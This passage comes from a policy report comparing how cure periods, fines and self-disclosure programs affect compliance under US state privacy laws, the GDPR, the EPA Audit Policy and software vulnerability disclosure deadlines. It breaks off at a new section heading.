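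ZwillGen's *First Year of CCPA Enforcement is Dominated by the “Cure” Period* (2021) reported that nobody had yet paid a public fine. The notices mostly concerned poor explanations of consumers' rights, mishandled requests not to sell personal data, and missing terms in contracts with service providers. IAPP's *Top 10 takeaways from the California AG's CCPA enforcement case examples* describes the 27 examples of cures that the attorney general's office published. The examples gave no company names or dates, so outsiders could not check how long a violation had lasted before the notice or whether the fix lasted.

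The office also gave consumers an online tool to tell a company directly that its "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link was missing or faulty. This meant more people were looking for violations, but only ones a website visitor could see.

In August 2022, while companies still had the right to cure, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid the first fine, $1.2 million. The attorney general alleged that Sephora had sold customers' data without telling them, had ignored browser signals that opted them out of such sales, and had not fixed these problems within 30 days of a notice.

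In February 2024 the delivery company DoorDash paid $375,000 over a 2020 sale of customer data. The attorney general argued that DoorDash could not cure the violation just by ending the sales, and that it also had to put customers back where they would have been if it had never sold their data. That is hard to do once other companies have passed the data on.

The right to cure expired in January 2023. The state has since announced much larger penalties:

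| Company | Announced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million |
| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.1 million |
| General Motors | May 2026 | $12.75 million |
| Lyft | October 2026 | $1.8 million |
| Federal Express | November 2026 | $2.975 million |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million |
| Filson | November 2026 | $217,987 |

The 2026 penalties in the table total about $20.4 million. General Motors paid a penalty for illegally selling the location data of hundreds of thousands of Californians. *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls it the largest penalty under the act at the time. Filson, a clothing company, paid less because it showed it could not afford a fine of several million dollars.

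Most of these fines came nearly three years or more after the cure right expired. In the meantime, California had also gained a second enforcer, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which can fine companies itself. The extra enforcement staff probably contributed at least as much to the fines as the end of the cure right did.

The faults had hardly changed since 2020 and 2021, when requests not to sell data were already a main subject of the notices. Lyft's app offered no way to opt out of the sale of personal data, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). CalPrivacy alleged that Hertz failed to process browser opt-out signals and made opting out needlessly difficult. Years of publicity about other companies' cures and fines had evidently not led these two large companies to get opt-outs right. Other companies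 may have done so, but they would not appear in a list of penalties.

The Hertz order also requires the company to keep looking for failures. Every quarter, Hertz must test whether its forms for privacy requests work, list the tracking technologies on its websites and apps, and test opt-outs on different browsers and phones, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Filson must stop selling data from visitors' devices to advertising companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it meets detailed duties, including audits and tests.

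CalPrivacy has also concentrated on violations that are easy to find. Its *Board decisions* names twelve companies in orders from September 2025 to August 2026. Eight of them had broken only the Delete Act, a separate law that requires data brokers to register with the state. A regulator can find an unregistered broker by comparing a list of known brokers with the register.

### Connecticut: many quick repairs and one false claim

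From July 2023 until the end of 2024, Connecticut gave companies sixty days to cure violations of its privacy law. The legislature asked the attorney general to report how many violations companies had cured in the first six months, but the office could not give a number. It reported sending more than a dozen notices, ten of them about privacy policies. Many companies responded quickly, but every case needed follow-up, and some of the fixes did not go far enough. One company claimed it was too small for the law to cover but changed its policy anyway because it hoped to grow.

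The Connecticut Attorney General's Office had sent over two dozen notices about privacy policies by the end of 2024, and nearly all the recipients had "taken steps to come into compliance", according to its *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). Taking steps is a weaker result than curing the violation. Typical steps were adding an opt-out link, explaining how to appeal a refused request, or deleting a sentence that implied consumers would have to pay to use their rights.

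Some companies changed their practices as well as their wording. A telehealth company that received a notice created a new process for obtaining consent and assessed the risks of how it handled health data. But changes in practice generally took longer. A carmaker quickly clarified its privacy notice after the office wrote to it about data from connected cars, but the office's wider investigation into what such cars collect was still open two years later.

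TicketNetwork, an online ticket seller, was the exception to this cooperation. Its privacy notice was largely unreadable and left out important rights, and some of the tools for using those rights did not work. The attorney general sent a cure notice on 9 November 2023, giving the company until 8 January 2024 to fix these problems.

TicketNetwork repeatedly told the Connecticut Attorney General's Office that it had fixed the problems when it had not, and it was slow to answer follow-up letters. The office's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025) describes it as the only recipient of a cure notice to have behaved this way. The company finished the repairs in December 2024, about eleven months late. It settled in July 2025 for $85,000 and must now review its privacy notice at least once a year and report on the consumer requests it receives.

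The case supports the view that a cure period needs a threat behind it, though the threat took twenty months to arrive. It also shows why a regulator should check a company's claim to have cured a violation. The office could check this one by reading a web page and trying the links. Texas's AI act requires a written statement from the company, which would be much harder to check if the repair was to a trained model.

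Companies that had received no letter did less well. The office still found privacy notices that nobody had updated for years, even after it described the common faults in a public report. Companies that knew the law applied to them could have found the gaps by reading their own notices.

Late reports of data breaches followed a similar pattern, although the cure period did not cover them. Connecticut gives companies at most sixty days after discovering a breach to tell the state and the people affected. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office sent dozens of warning letters about delays in 2024 and another 63 in 2025, according to its *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). Omni Healthcare took more than fourteen months to report a ransomware attack and paid $105,000. Warning some companies did not get all the others to report on time, though the number of letters also depends on how hard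 the office looked for delays.

The attorney general's requests to the legislature were largely about which companies and data the law covered. About a third of the complaints in the first six months concerned exempt companies or data, so the office could not require a cure. Legislators agreed to several of the requests in 2025. Since July 2026 the law has applied to businesses that handle the data of more than 35,000 residents, down from 100,000, and to any business that sells personal data. Companies can no longer use minors' data for targeted advertising, even with consent.

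### Oregon: faster repairs, steady complaints

Oregon's law took effect in July 2024 with a 30-day cure period. In the first six months, the state opened and closed 21 cases involving cure letters, and most companies updated their notices or request forms quickly, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025). Some of these were "light" letters, in which the state asked 20 data brokers only to add a missing mention of Oregon's law to their privacy notices.

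The Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025) lists 214 complaints received by the end of the first year. Only 130 concerned the privacy law, and 39 of those involved exempt companies or data. The remaining 91 led to 38 cases that the state had opened and closed by July 2025. Others of those 91 were duplicates, were still open, or concerned companies that were already complying or were too small for the law to apply.

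The 38 closed cases suggest that the process was fairly quick for the companies it reached. They can't be used to calculate a cure rate, because the state did not publish how many letters had not yet led to a repair.

Complaints, which give a rough idea of what was happening elsewhere, barely changed. Oregon received about 18 a month in the first six months, 17 a month in the next six, and 17 a month from July to September 2025, based on the later total in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025). Complaints might have fallen if companies had been checking themselves and fixing what they found. But the state was also advertising the law to consumers, which could have raised complaints even while compliance improved, so the figures are only weak evidence that companies were not looking for problems.

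Oregon was the first state to let consumers ask for a list of the specific companies that had received their data. More than a year after the law took effect, many of the companies that people complained about still either didn't mention this right or offered it but mishandled the requests. A company could have discovered that it was mishandling requests by sending itself a test request.

### New Jersey: ten letters that all ended well

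New Jersey published ten letters alleging 37 violations, and the companies resolved every letter without further action. The state released only resolved letters, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, so the published set could not include any that companies had failed to resolve. Any company that had ignored its letter would probably have been under a confidential investigation.

Nine of the letters faulted companies for not properly explaining how consumers could use their rights, and eight for not offering a clear way to appeal a refusal. Only one concerned data security. All ten recipients were on California's public register of data brokers, which New Jersey may have used to find companies to check.

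Troutman Pepper Locke also compared some of the companies' privacy notices before and after the letters. One company restructured its notice substantially and added an email address for appeals. Another made modest changes and still seemed to send all requests through a single "unsubscribe" page. A third company's latest notice came nearly a year after its letter, and other states' laws may have prompted the change. A "resolved" letter could therefore mean anything from a thorough repair to a light edit.

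### What a high cure rate can show

These records are good evidence that companies will repair a visible fault once a regulator has described it and set a deadline, but weaker evidence about difficult repairs. Connecticut and Oregon had to send a notice only if they thought a cure was possible, so the violations hardest to repair may be missing from the figures. Connecticut sent only two notices about minors' privacy in the first year of its new rules, partly because many of the problems were complex and not easily "fixed". It relied more on requests for information.

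A cure rate also leaves out any faults that companies find and fix without a letter from the regulator. Suppose 3,000 companies have faulty privacy notices and the regulator writes to 30 of them. If 29 fix their notices, the cure rate is 97%, but the number of faulty notices has fallen by only about 1%. If another 1,000 companies read about the letters and fixed their own notices, the cure rate would still be 97%.

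Counting those 1,000 would require checking companies that had not received a letter. Investigators could draw a random sample, inspect the websites for the same faults at regular intervals, and send test requests to see whether the companies delete data or stop selling it. Connecticut's office reviewed a range of privacy policies in 2023, but it published the number of notices it sent rather than the share of policies that were faulty.

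The sample would also need a comparison group, because compliance may improve anyway as companies get used to a law. Suppose 60% of companies comply in each of two similar states. One state ends its cure right, and a year later 72% comply there, compared with 68% in the state that kept it. The best estimate is then that ending the right caused 4 points of the 12-point rise.

### The sunsets of 2025 and 2026

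The many sunsets since the start of 2025 offer a chance to make this comparison. Eight states ended a guaranteed right to cure privacy violations in 2025 or 2026:

| State | Days to cure | Right ended |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 60 | 1 January 2025 |
| Connecticut | 60 | 1 January 2025 |
| Montana | 60 | 1 October 2025 |
| Delaware | 60 | 31 December 2025 |
| New Hampshire | 60 | 31 December 2025 |
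| Oregon | 30 | 1 January 2026 |
| Minnesota | 30 | 31 January 2026 |
| New Jersey | 30 | July 2026 |

Law firms disagree about the expiry date of New Jersey's cure provision. Troutman Pepper Locke gives 1 July, while Day Pitney gives 15 July, eighteen months after the law took effect. Maryland's cure provision is due to expire on 1 April 2027, the last of the dates listed in Mondaq's *Oregon's Privacy Law*.

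The privacy laws of Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas, Utah and Virginia give companies a permanent right to cure violations. The cure period ranges from 30 days in most of these states to 90 in Iowa. These states could serve as the comparison group.

Oregon's attorney general can now take enforcement action without first giving a company time to cure, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, according to Stoel Rives' *Oregon Privacy Compliance in 2026*. But regulators can still choose to write to companies first. Connecticut does this for faulty privacy notices, though it now sends notices of violation instead of cure notices. If regulators remain as lenient with most companies as before, the end of a cure period may change little except for companies that ignore the letters.

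Comparing states is also difficult because many companies publish a single privacy notice for the whole country. A company that improves its notice because Oregon's cure right has ended will improve it for Texans too, so comparing the two states would understate the effect of ending that right. Researchers could avoid this by studying duties that only some states impose.

Oregon's duty to list specific recipients could help test whether ending a cure right makes companies prepare. Oregon introduced the duty in 2024 with a cure right, and Connecticut introduced a similar but narrower duty in July 2026 without a cure right. Surveying companies a year after each date could show whether more of them were ready in Connecticut. Companies might do better there simply because they had already built the system for Oregon, but finding no improvement would count against the idea that losing the cure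 right made them prepare.

Companies in Connecticut had to honor browser opt-out signals from 1 January 2025, the day the guaranteed cure right ended, so they could not count on a chance to fix violations without penalty. That August, Connecticut joined California and Colorado in writing to businesses that did not appear to be honoring the signals. The letters show that ending the cure right was not enough to make every company test its website, but without a count of the businesses that did comply, they do not show that ending it had no effect.

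### The GDPR's two-year grace window

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was a much larger test of a grace window. The EU adopted it in April 2016, but companies did not have to comply until 25 May 2018. Many of the changes would appear on public websites, so researchers could observe companies that no regulator had ever contacted.

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) tracked 6,579 popular websites across all 28 EU member states from December 2017 to October 2018. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to the May 2018 deadline. By then, 84.5% of all the sites had a policy, and about 62% displayed a notice about cookies, the small files that can track visitors, up 16 percentage points from January. Progress slowed noticeably after May.

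These visible changes clustered around the end of the two-year grace window. That fits the prediction that companies given such a window will start as late as they can, but it doesn't prove it. A company has little reason to publish a new privacy policy months before the law requires it, and it may have spent those months mapping its data or renegotiating contracts, which wouldn't show on its website.

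Degeling and colleagues concluded that websites had become more transparent, but that users still lacked practical ways to accept or refuse tracking. Counting cookie notices would therefore have overstated how well companies were complying, and counting "resolved" cure letters might do the same.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined whether the changes lasted. The study tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology companies whose tools they used, for example to measure traffic or show advertisements. Such tools often collect visitors' data, so dropping some of them is a more substantial change than rewriting a policy. In the week after the deadline, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for EU visitors, but the overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018.

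The effect persisted for advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Regulators did not choose them at random, so differences between advertising and other services may explain this. Still, the pattern suggests that a deadline can produce a burst of compliance and that continued scrutiny helps sustain it.

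## Whether rewarding self-disclosure uncovered serious environmental violations

The EPA's Audit Policy, which has rewarded self-disclosure since 1995, is a better test than cure notices of whether leniency leads companies to look for failures. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* reports that more than 10,000 companies and other organizations have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities. Most violations in the published cases were missing paperwork, although some evidence suggests that facilities with good records had fewer accidents after they used the policy.

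### The terms of the Audit Policy

The main terms have hardly changed since EPA revised the policy in 2000. A company can avoid the entire punitive part of the penalty if it reports a violation within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. If the discovery was not systematic, the reduction is 75%. The company must also take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with EPA. The original policy allowed only 10 days for the report, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*.

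EPA can still collect what the company gained by violating the law, and it gives two reasons for doing so. Companies that expect to repay their savings have a reason to comply on time, just as taxpayers have a reason to pay on time when they expect to owe interest. Collecting the gain also protects competitors that paid to comply from the start. California's attorney general later complained that cure rights were unfair to companies that had already paid to comply.

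EPA generally won't recommend criminal charges against a company that discloses a possible crime if the company acted in good faith and adopts a systematic approach to preventing repeats. However, the Department of Justice makes the final decision, and employees remain liable for their own crimes. EPA also promises not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations, though it can seek information when it has independent evidence of a violation.

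Under the exclusion for repeat violations, a company also gets no credit if the violation was part of a pattern at several of its facilities within the past five years. Someone who has just bought a facility does not inherit the previous owner's record for this purpose.

EPA refuses credit for violations that caused serious actual harm, may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, or broke the terms of an existing order or settlement. These exclusions remove the reward in some of the cases where an early report would be most valuable. For example, a company that suspects it has been leaking a dangerous chemical for months has less to gain from confirming it than one that suspects it forgot to file a form.

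### State laws on secrecy and immunity

Many businesses thought the policy offered too little, because it was only guidance, did not forgive what a company had gained from its violations, and left some doubt about criminal charges. After well-publicized cases such as the Coors brewery's, many states went further and passed laws granting audit privilege, immunity or both. An audit *privilege* prevents opponents from obtaining a company's internal audit documents or using them as evidence in court. *Immunity* spares a company the penalty for violations that it discovers in an audit, reports and corrects.

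Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993. By August 2001, twenty states offered both privilege and immunity, five offered only privilege, and Rhode Island offered only immunity, according to an EPA list cited in *Big field, small potatoes*. EPA argued that these "secrecy and amnesty" policies were far too broad, and threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that adopted them.

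A company has to report and repair a violation to get immunity, but a privilege can also protect a company that finds a violation and does nothing about it. The legal scholar David Dana argued in 1996 that privileges would weaken companies' incentives to prevent and fix violations. Immunity may reduce prevention more directly, though, because it removes a penalty, whereas a privilege leaves the full penalty in place if an inspector finds the violation independently.

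Michigan offers both protections, but a company that wants immunity must notify the state before it begins the audit. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012) explains that the notice must name the facility and describe the audit's timing and general scope. Advance notice makes it harder for a company to claim that the audit uncovered a violation it already knew about. It also gives the state a record of planned audits, including any that found nothing. The federal policy produces no such record, since EPA usually learns of an audit only if the company reports a violation.

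### What companies reported

EPA initially judged the policy a success, largely because companies were using it. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the number of disclosures had risen every year. In a survey of companies that had used the policy, 88% said they would use it again. These figures don't show whether the policy was uncovering serious violations, because a company can be very satisfied with a policy that forgives it for trivial ones.

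An EPA newsletter from March 1998 shows the kinds of violations included in the totals. It highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid, and the other 89 were missing plans for preventing diesel spills. EPA then reached agreements with ten more telecommunications companies covering 1,300 violations, most of which were also failures to report.

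In *Big field, small potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico checked whether the GTE case was typical. They obtained the files of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which covered about 3,400 violations, and classified each violation by type. They compared these with more than 16,000 violations that EPA had found through ordinary enforcement in the same years.

| Type of violation | Found by EPA | Disclosed under the Audit Policy |
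|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 17.0% | 91.5% |
| Other, including emissions | 83.0% | 8.5% |

The telecommunications cases probably do not explain why most of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. They could account for as many as 1,900 of the 3,400 violations, but even if all 1,900 were in the sample and every one was a reporting failure, about 81% of the remaining violations would also have concerned reporting or record-keeping.

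A missing report can be serious, because local authorities cannot prepare for a spill if a company does not tell them about a large store of a toxic chemical. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore compared the fines that EPA proposed before any reduction for disclosure, as a rough measure of severity. These fines also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

Some of the difference in the table reflects what companies were allowed to disclose for credit, not what they chose to look for. The policy excludes violations involving serious harm and violations found through legally required monitoring, which rules out many serious cases. For example, the Clean Water Act requires facilities to measure what they discharge, so a company that discovers an illegal discharge this way cannot get credit for disclosing it. The difference therefore doesn't prove that companies were confessing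 to small violations in order to hide large ones.

The case files are also incomplete. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) notes that EPA's Midwestern office listed 31 self-disclosure cases on its website, but only seven appeared in the agency's public files. EPA had closed nine of the 31 by letter without a formal complaint. Nobody knows whether the missing cases were more or less serious than those in the files.

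Other data show a similar pattern. Stretesky's *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 that EPA had caught. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires companies to report hazardous chemicals, accounted for 58% of cases among the disclosers and 8% among the companies EPA caught. More recently, Kirkland put EPCRA's share of disclosed violations at about 55% and that of the Clean Air Act, the next largest, at 17%.

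Stretesky suggests that companies disclose reporting violations because doing so is fairly safe. The average administrative fine for an EPCRA violation was $13,874, which a company might consider excessive for a missing form, and admitting the violation exposes the company to little further liability. Admitting to illegal emissions is riskier because the penalty is less predictable. EPA's waiver covers only EPA's own penalties, so a neighbor who became ill could still sue.

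*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* reports that companies did disclose some more serious violations, such as sending hazardous waste to unauthorized facilities and operating without legally required air pollution controls. Inspectors might have taken years to find these. But such cases were a small minority of those that Pfaff and Sanchirico could examine.

### Whether inspections lead companies to disclose

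The third view of leniency predicts that leniency will attract more disclosures if companies expect to be caught. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that conducted environmental audits said that one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. More than half of the survey's respondents said they would audit more if EPA reduced penalties for what they found and corrected. However, these answers didn't commit companies to anything, and companies had an obvious interest in lower penalties.

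Stretesky used data on what companies had actually done to test whether inspections and enforcement actions were linked to disclosure. Neither had a statistically significant link once Stretesky adjusted for differences between the companies that disclosed violations and those that EPA caught. The disclosers had averaged 0.89 inspections per facility in the previous two years, compared with 0.37 for the others, and had faced more than twice as many enforcement actions, but they were also larger and had more reporting violations. Stretesky concluded that spending more on inspections would do little to increase self-policing.

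The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the study left out companies that broke the law but neither disclosed it nor got caught. To see why this omission matters, suppose 2,000 companies are violating the law, and inspectors visit half of them often and the other half rarely.

| | Disclose | Caught | Stay silent, not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 companies inspected often | 100 | 200 | 700 |
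| 1,000 companies inspected rarely | 50 | 100 | 850 |

In this example, frequent inspections double the number of disclosures and the number of companies caught, so disclosers make up a third of the known violators in both groups. A study that compared disclosers only with companies caught would find no link between inspections and disclosure.

Other research has linked enforcement to self-disclosure. The 2007 draft of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* describes an earlier study by its authors, Toffel and Short, in which facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for attention. The draft also cites a 2005 study by Stretesky and Gabriel, in which companies in industries and regions with many inspections were more likely to disclose Clean Air Act violations than to have regulators discover them.

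Stretesky's two studies may disagree because one covered a narrower set of violations. The larger study covered six environmental laws, and most of its disclosures concerned reporting duties. Inspectors may rarely look for a missing form, so more inspections would not necessarily make a company worry more about one. Inspectors are more likely to notice a factory's air pollution equipment. If so, the threat of inspection matters mainly for the violations that inspectors look for.

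EPA also wrote to companies in selected industries to tell them about the policy and, in some cases, to warn them that inspections would follow. It told small steel mills that the policy was a unique opportunity to ensure compliance before EPA and the states increased their inspections. In Stretesky's data, 31% of the companies that disclosed violations were in industries that had been sent letters, compared with 7% of the companies that EPA caught. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Stretesky compared companies within the same industry, but the letters seemed to have more effect on small companies. Large companies were more likely to know about the policy already.

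### Whether companies did better after disclosing

Even a trivial disclosure could be useful if it came from a company that had started to inspect itself properly. An audit that turns up an unfiled form may also turn up a corroded valve, which the company can replace before it leaks. The company would then have no violation to disclose, so the policy could have prevented more pollution than the disclosures suggest.

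*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* provides the best evidence on this question. In the 2008 version, Toffel and Short studied 688 facilities that had disclosed violations under the policy and were subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched each one with facilities in the same industry that had disclosed nothing but had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years, for a total of 19,986 facilities. They compared how the two groups changed after the disclosure.

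Toffel and Short measured performance by counting toxic releases outside normal operations, such as those from leaking or ruptured tanks, at facilities required to report them. Regular audits could plausibly prevent some of these releases. For example, a New Jersey regulator told Toffel and Short that a storage tank must have a barrier around it large enough to hold its contents if it ruptures, and that keeping these barriers in good repair can prevent further pollution.

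After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than would otherwise have been expected, or about 0.35 fewer a year. They had averaged 1.7 a year before. Inspections also fell, by 17%. But the benefits depended on a facility's record. Toffel and Short counted a record as clean if regulators had neither cited the facility for a violation nor taken enforcement action against it in the year of the disclosure or the two years before.

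| Change after disclosure, relative to similar facilities | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases outside normal operations | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Inspections | 23% fewer | No clear change |

Regulators therefore seem to have responded sensibly. They relaxed their scrutiny of the facilities that were improving and watched the others as closely as before. EPA had not promised fewer inspections, and a former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". On average, though, disclosing did not lead to more inspections.

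Releases from facilities with poor records fell by an estimated 7%, which could easily have been chance, but the data do not rule out a modest improvement. The difference between the two groups was only borderline statistically significant.

Matching also can't remove every difference between facilities that disclose and those that don't. A facility might hire a better environmental manager, who reports old violations and repairs leaking tanks. The repairs would look like an effect of the policy, although the manager might have made them without it. Because companies report their own toxic releases, a change in how carefully they count could also affect the results.

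The previous year's draft was more favorable, concluding that disclosers in general went on to improve their compliance records. It measured improvement by the violations for which regulators cited a facility. Citations are a less reliable measure here than toxic releases, which don't depend on inspectors. A facility may receive fewer citations simply because inspectors visit less often or are more lenient with a company that has cooperated.

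Stafford instead studied facilities covered by the policy whether or not they had disclosed anything. The data covered about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large amounts of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001, including years before and after the policy began. The outcome was whether inspectors found at least one violation at a facility in a given year. Since inspectors do not choose facilities at random, Stafford estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together.

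Without leniency, a typical facility had an estimated 30% chance of an inspection and a 21% chance of a violation each year. The table shows the estimated effect, in percentage points, of adding each policy to those above it.

| Policy added | Chance of inspection | Chance of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Audit Policy | +1 | −3 |
| State audit privilege | −3 | −3 |
| State immunity | +4 | +1 |
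| State self-disclosure policy | −10 | −4 |

With all four in place, the facility's estimated chance of a violation fell from 21% to 12%. The state self-disclosure policies, which generally reduce penalties even without an audit, had the largest effect. Stafford found little reason to think federal or state leniency had worsened compliance, which counts against the objection that leniency lets polluters break the rules without consequence.

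The evidence that the federal policy improved compliance is weak, however. Across most of the country, it had no statistically significant effect on violations. Violations fell in the EPA region that includes California and rose in the region that includes Colorado. The policy also began everywhere at once, so Stafford could compare only the years before and after it. Anything else that changed in the mid-1990s might explain any difference between them.

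The state laws allow a better comparison, because some states passed them and others did not. But if a privilege keeps inspectors from seeing a company's audit documents, they may find fewer violations even if the company commits just as many. Stafford's data also exclude violations that companies disclosed under the federal policy, so a facility that repeatedly broke the law and disclosed it could appear to comply.

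Researchers could study audits more directly in Michigan because companies there had to announce them. In a 2011 study of the state's hazardous waste producers, Evans and colleagues found no significant effect of auditing on long-term compliance. The same year, Madhu Khanna and Diah Widyawati studied facilities owned by S&P 500 companies and found better compliance with the Clean Air Act at those whose parent companies said they had an audit program. Both studies tried to account for companies choosing whether to audit.

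Both results could be correct. One study measured long-term compliance with waste rules, and the other measured compliance with air pollution rules at about the same time as the audit program. An audit might lead a company to fix that year's violations without preventing later ones. The Michigan sample also included small waste producers, which may have had fewer resources to act on their audit findings than a plant owned by one of the country's largest companies.

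The two studies also defined auditing differently. Khanna and Widyawati relied on what the parent company said, while the Michigan study used each facility's own notices. These do not always match. Evans and colleagues found that 16 of the 171 companies with several facilities in Michigan had announced audits at some facilities but not others. Those 16 owned 140 of the 730 facilities. In a further analysis of Clean Air Act compliance, the estimated effect of auditing changed depending on whether the researchers accounted for how companies made these auditing decisions.

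These studies provide better evidence about what companies disclosed than about what they found, because none counted the serious violations that companies found, repaired and never reported. Counting those would require companies' private audit records, which the state privilege laws help companies keep secret.

### How carefully EPA checks disclosures

The policy attracted so many disclosures that EPA had trouble resolving them promptly. In 2015, EPA moved most of them to an online system called eDisclosure, without changing the policy's conditions. A company can report a suspected violation and use the following weeks to find out whether it occurred. The company normally has 60 days from the report to certify that it has fixed the problem, but the deadline for the repair is still counted from the date of discovery.

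The system divides disclosures into two categories. The first covers most EPCRA reporting violations that meet all the conditions. EPA automatically issues a notice confirming that these cases are closed without a penalty, provided the company's information is accurate and complete. The agency only spot-checks these disclosures.

The second category includes violations of every other environmental law, as well as failures to report a chemical release. In this category, the company receives only an automatic letter acknowledging its disclosure. EPA decides whether the company qualifies for a reduced penalty only if it later considers taking enforcement action.

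This arrangement gives companies the most certainty about the least serious violations. A company that discloses an unfiled chemical inventory can have the case closed automatically, while one that discloses illegal air pollution may not learn whether it has earned the waiver. The difference is reasonable because EPA should not forgive a serious violation without examining it. But the arrangement makes sense only if the agency does examine the second category.

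EPA had said it would screen companies' self-disclosures for criminal conduct and imminent hazards, but in June 2022 its Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found that it often did not. EPA had no written national guidance on how to screen them, and most of its regional offices did so inconsistently or not at all, according to Kirkland. Some staff did not know who was responsible for the screening. A company could therefore have reported a dangerous problem without anyone at EPA noticing the danger.

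The Inspector General also found that EPA had no performance measures for the system and did not systematically track the policy's results. More than 25 years after the policy began, the agency could count disclosures but not measure how much harm they had prevented. EPA agreed to write guidance, train staff and develop performance measures, and set itself deadlines of September 2022 and September 2023.

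The policy may matter more now than it did then. Kelley Drye's *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* describes an EPA that prefers voluntary disclosure and help with compliance to adversarial enforcement. If the agency also inspects less, that will test whether companies keep disclosing violations when they have less reason to expect an inspection.

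## How disclosure deadlines changed the speed of software repairs

Under the EPA's policy, a company chooses whether to reveal what it has found, but in software an outsider often finds the failure and decides when the public will learn about it. Security researchers search other companies' products for flaws that would let an attacker steal data or take over a device. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the maker privately, gives it until the disclosure deadline to release a repair (a patch), and then publishes the flaw whether or not the maker has released one.

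A disclosure deadline resembles a cure period because both start when somebody else reports a failure. But when a cure period runs out, an attorney general still has to bring a case, and TicketNetwork, for example, settled twenty months after its notice. When a disclosure deadline runs out, whoever found the flaw can publish it the same day without waiting for a prosecutor.

Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers harm the company's customers, whereas a fine falls on the company itself. The finder therefore wants a deadline short enough to hurry the company but long enough for it to finish the patch.

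### How long the deadline should be

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled this choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a faster patch costs the maker more, while a slower one leaves customers at risk for longer, since attackers may find the flaw themselves. The maker bears only part of the customers' losses, so it usually takes longer than is best for society. Only the maker can write the patch, but a coordinator acting in the public interest can set how long the flaw stays secret.

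Suppose a patch costs $36 million divided by the number of days the software maker takes, so a 90-day patch costs $400,000 and a 60-day patch costs $600,000. An unpatched flaw costs customers an average of $10,000 a day while it is secret and $100,000 a day once it is public. The maker bears a tenth of these losses, for example through lost sales.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total |
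|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 190 | $0.2 million | $1.9 million | $2.1 million |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $0.4 million | $0.9 million | $1.3 million |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| 30 days | Day 60 | $0.6 million | $3.3 million | $3.9 million |

Without a deadline, the maker waits until about day 190 to patch, when another day's delay would cost as much as it saves. A 60-day deadline gives the lowest total cost. Cutting the deadline to 30 days doesn't bring the patch any sooner, because the maker would rather accept a month of public exposure than pay $1.2 million for a 30-day patch. Customers then do worse than they would with no deadline.

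Arora, Telang and Xu also found that more time does not always produce a better patch. If some customers can protect themselves without a patch, perhaps by switching off a feature, the best deadline is shorter. Customers who can't do that may be harmed when the flaw is published earlier.

*Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2007) presents a rival model in which the best disclosure policy always gets a patch from a single maker, but not because of the threat of publication. Even a policy with no time limit can be enough. The two models conflict less than they first appear to, because the maker in the example bears some of its customers' losses and so eventually releases a patch even without a deadline. The deadline changes the release date by 130 days.

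Cavusoglu and colleagues found that when a flaw affects several software makers, even the best disclosure policy cannot guarantee that all of them will release a patch. If the policy does lead all of them to do so, the common deadline falls between the deadlines that would suit each maker separately, so it is too short for some and too long for others.

Deadlines might also encourage makers to search for flaws in their own software. In the example, a maker that finds its own flaw can take 190 days to patch it, which costs the maker about $380,000. If an outsider finds the flaw and sets a 60-day deadline, the maker pays $660,000. Finding the flaw first therefore saves the maker money if an outsider would have found it anyway, but customers wait longer for the patch. Records of disclosure deadlines can't show whether makers respond this way, because they include only the flaws that outsiders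 reported.

### What publication does to makers and users

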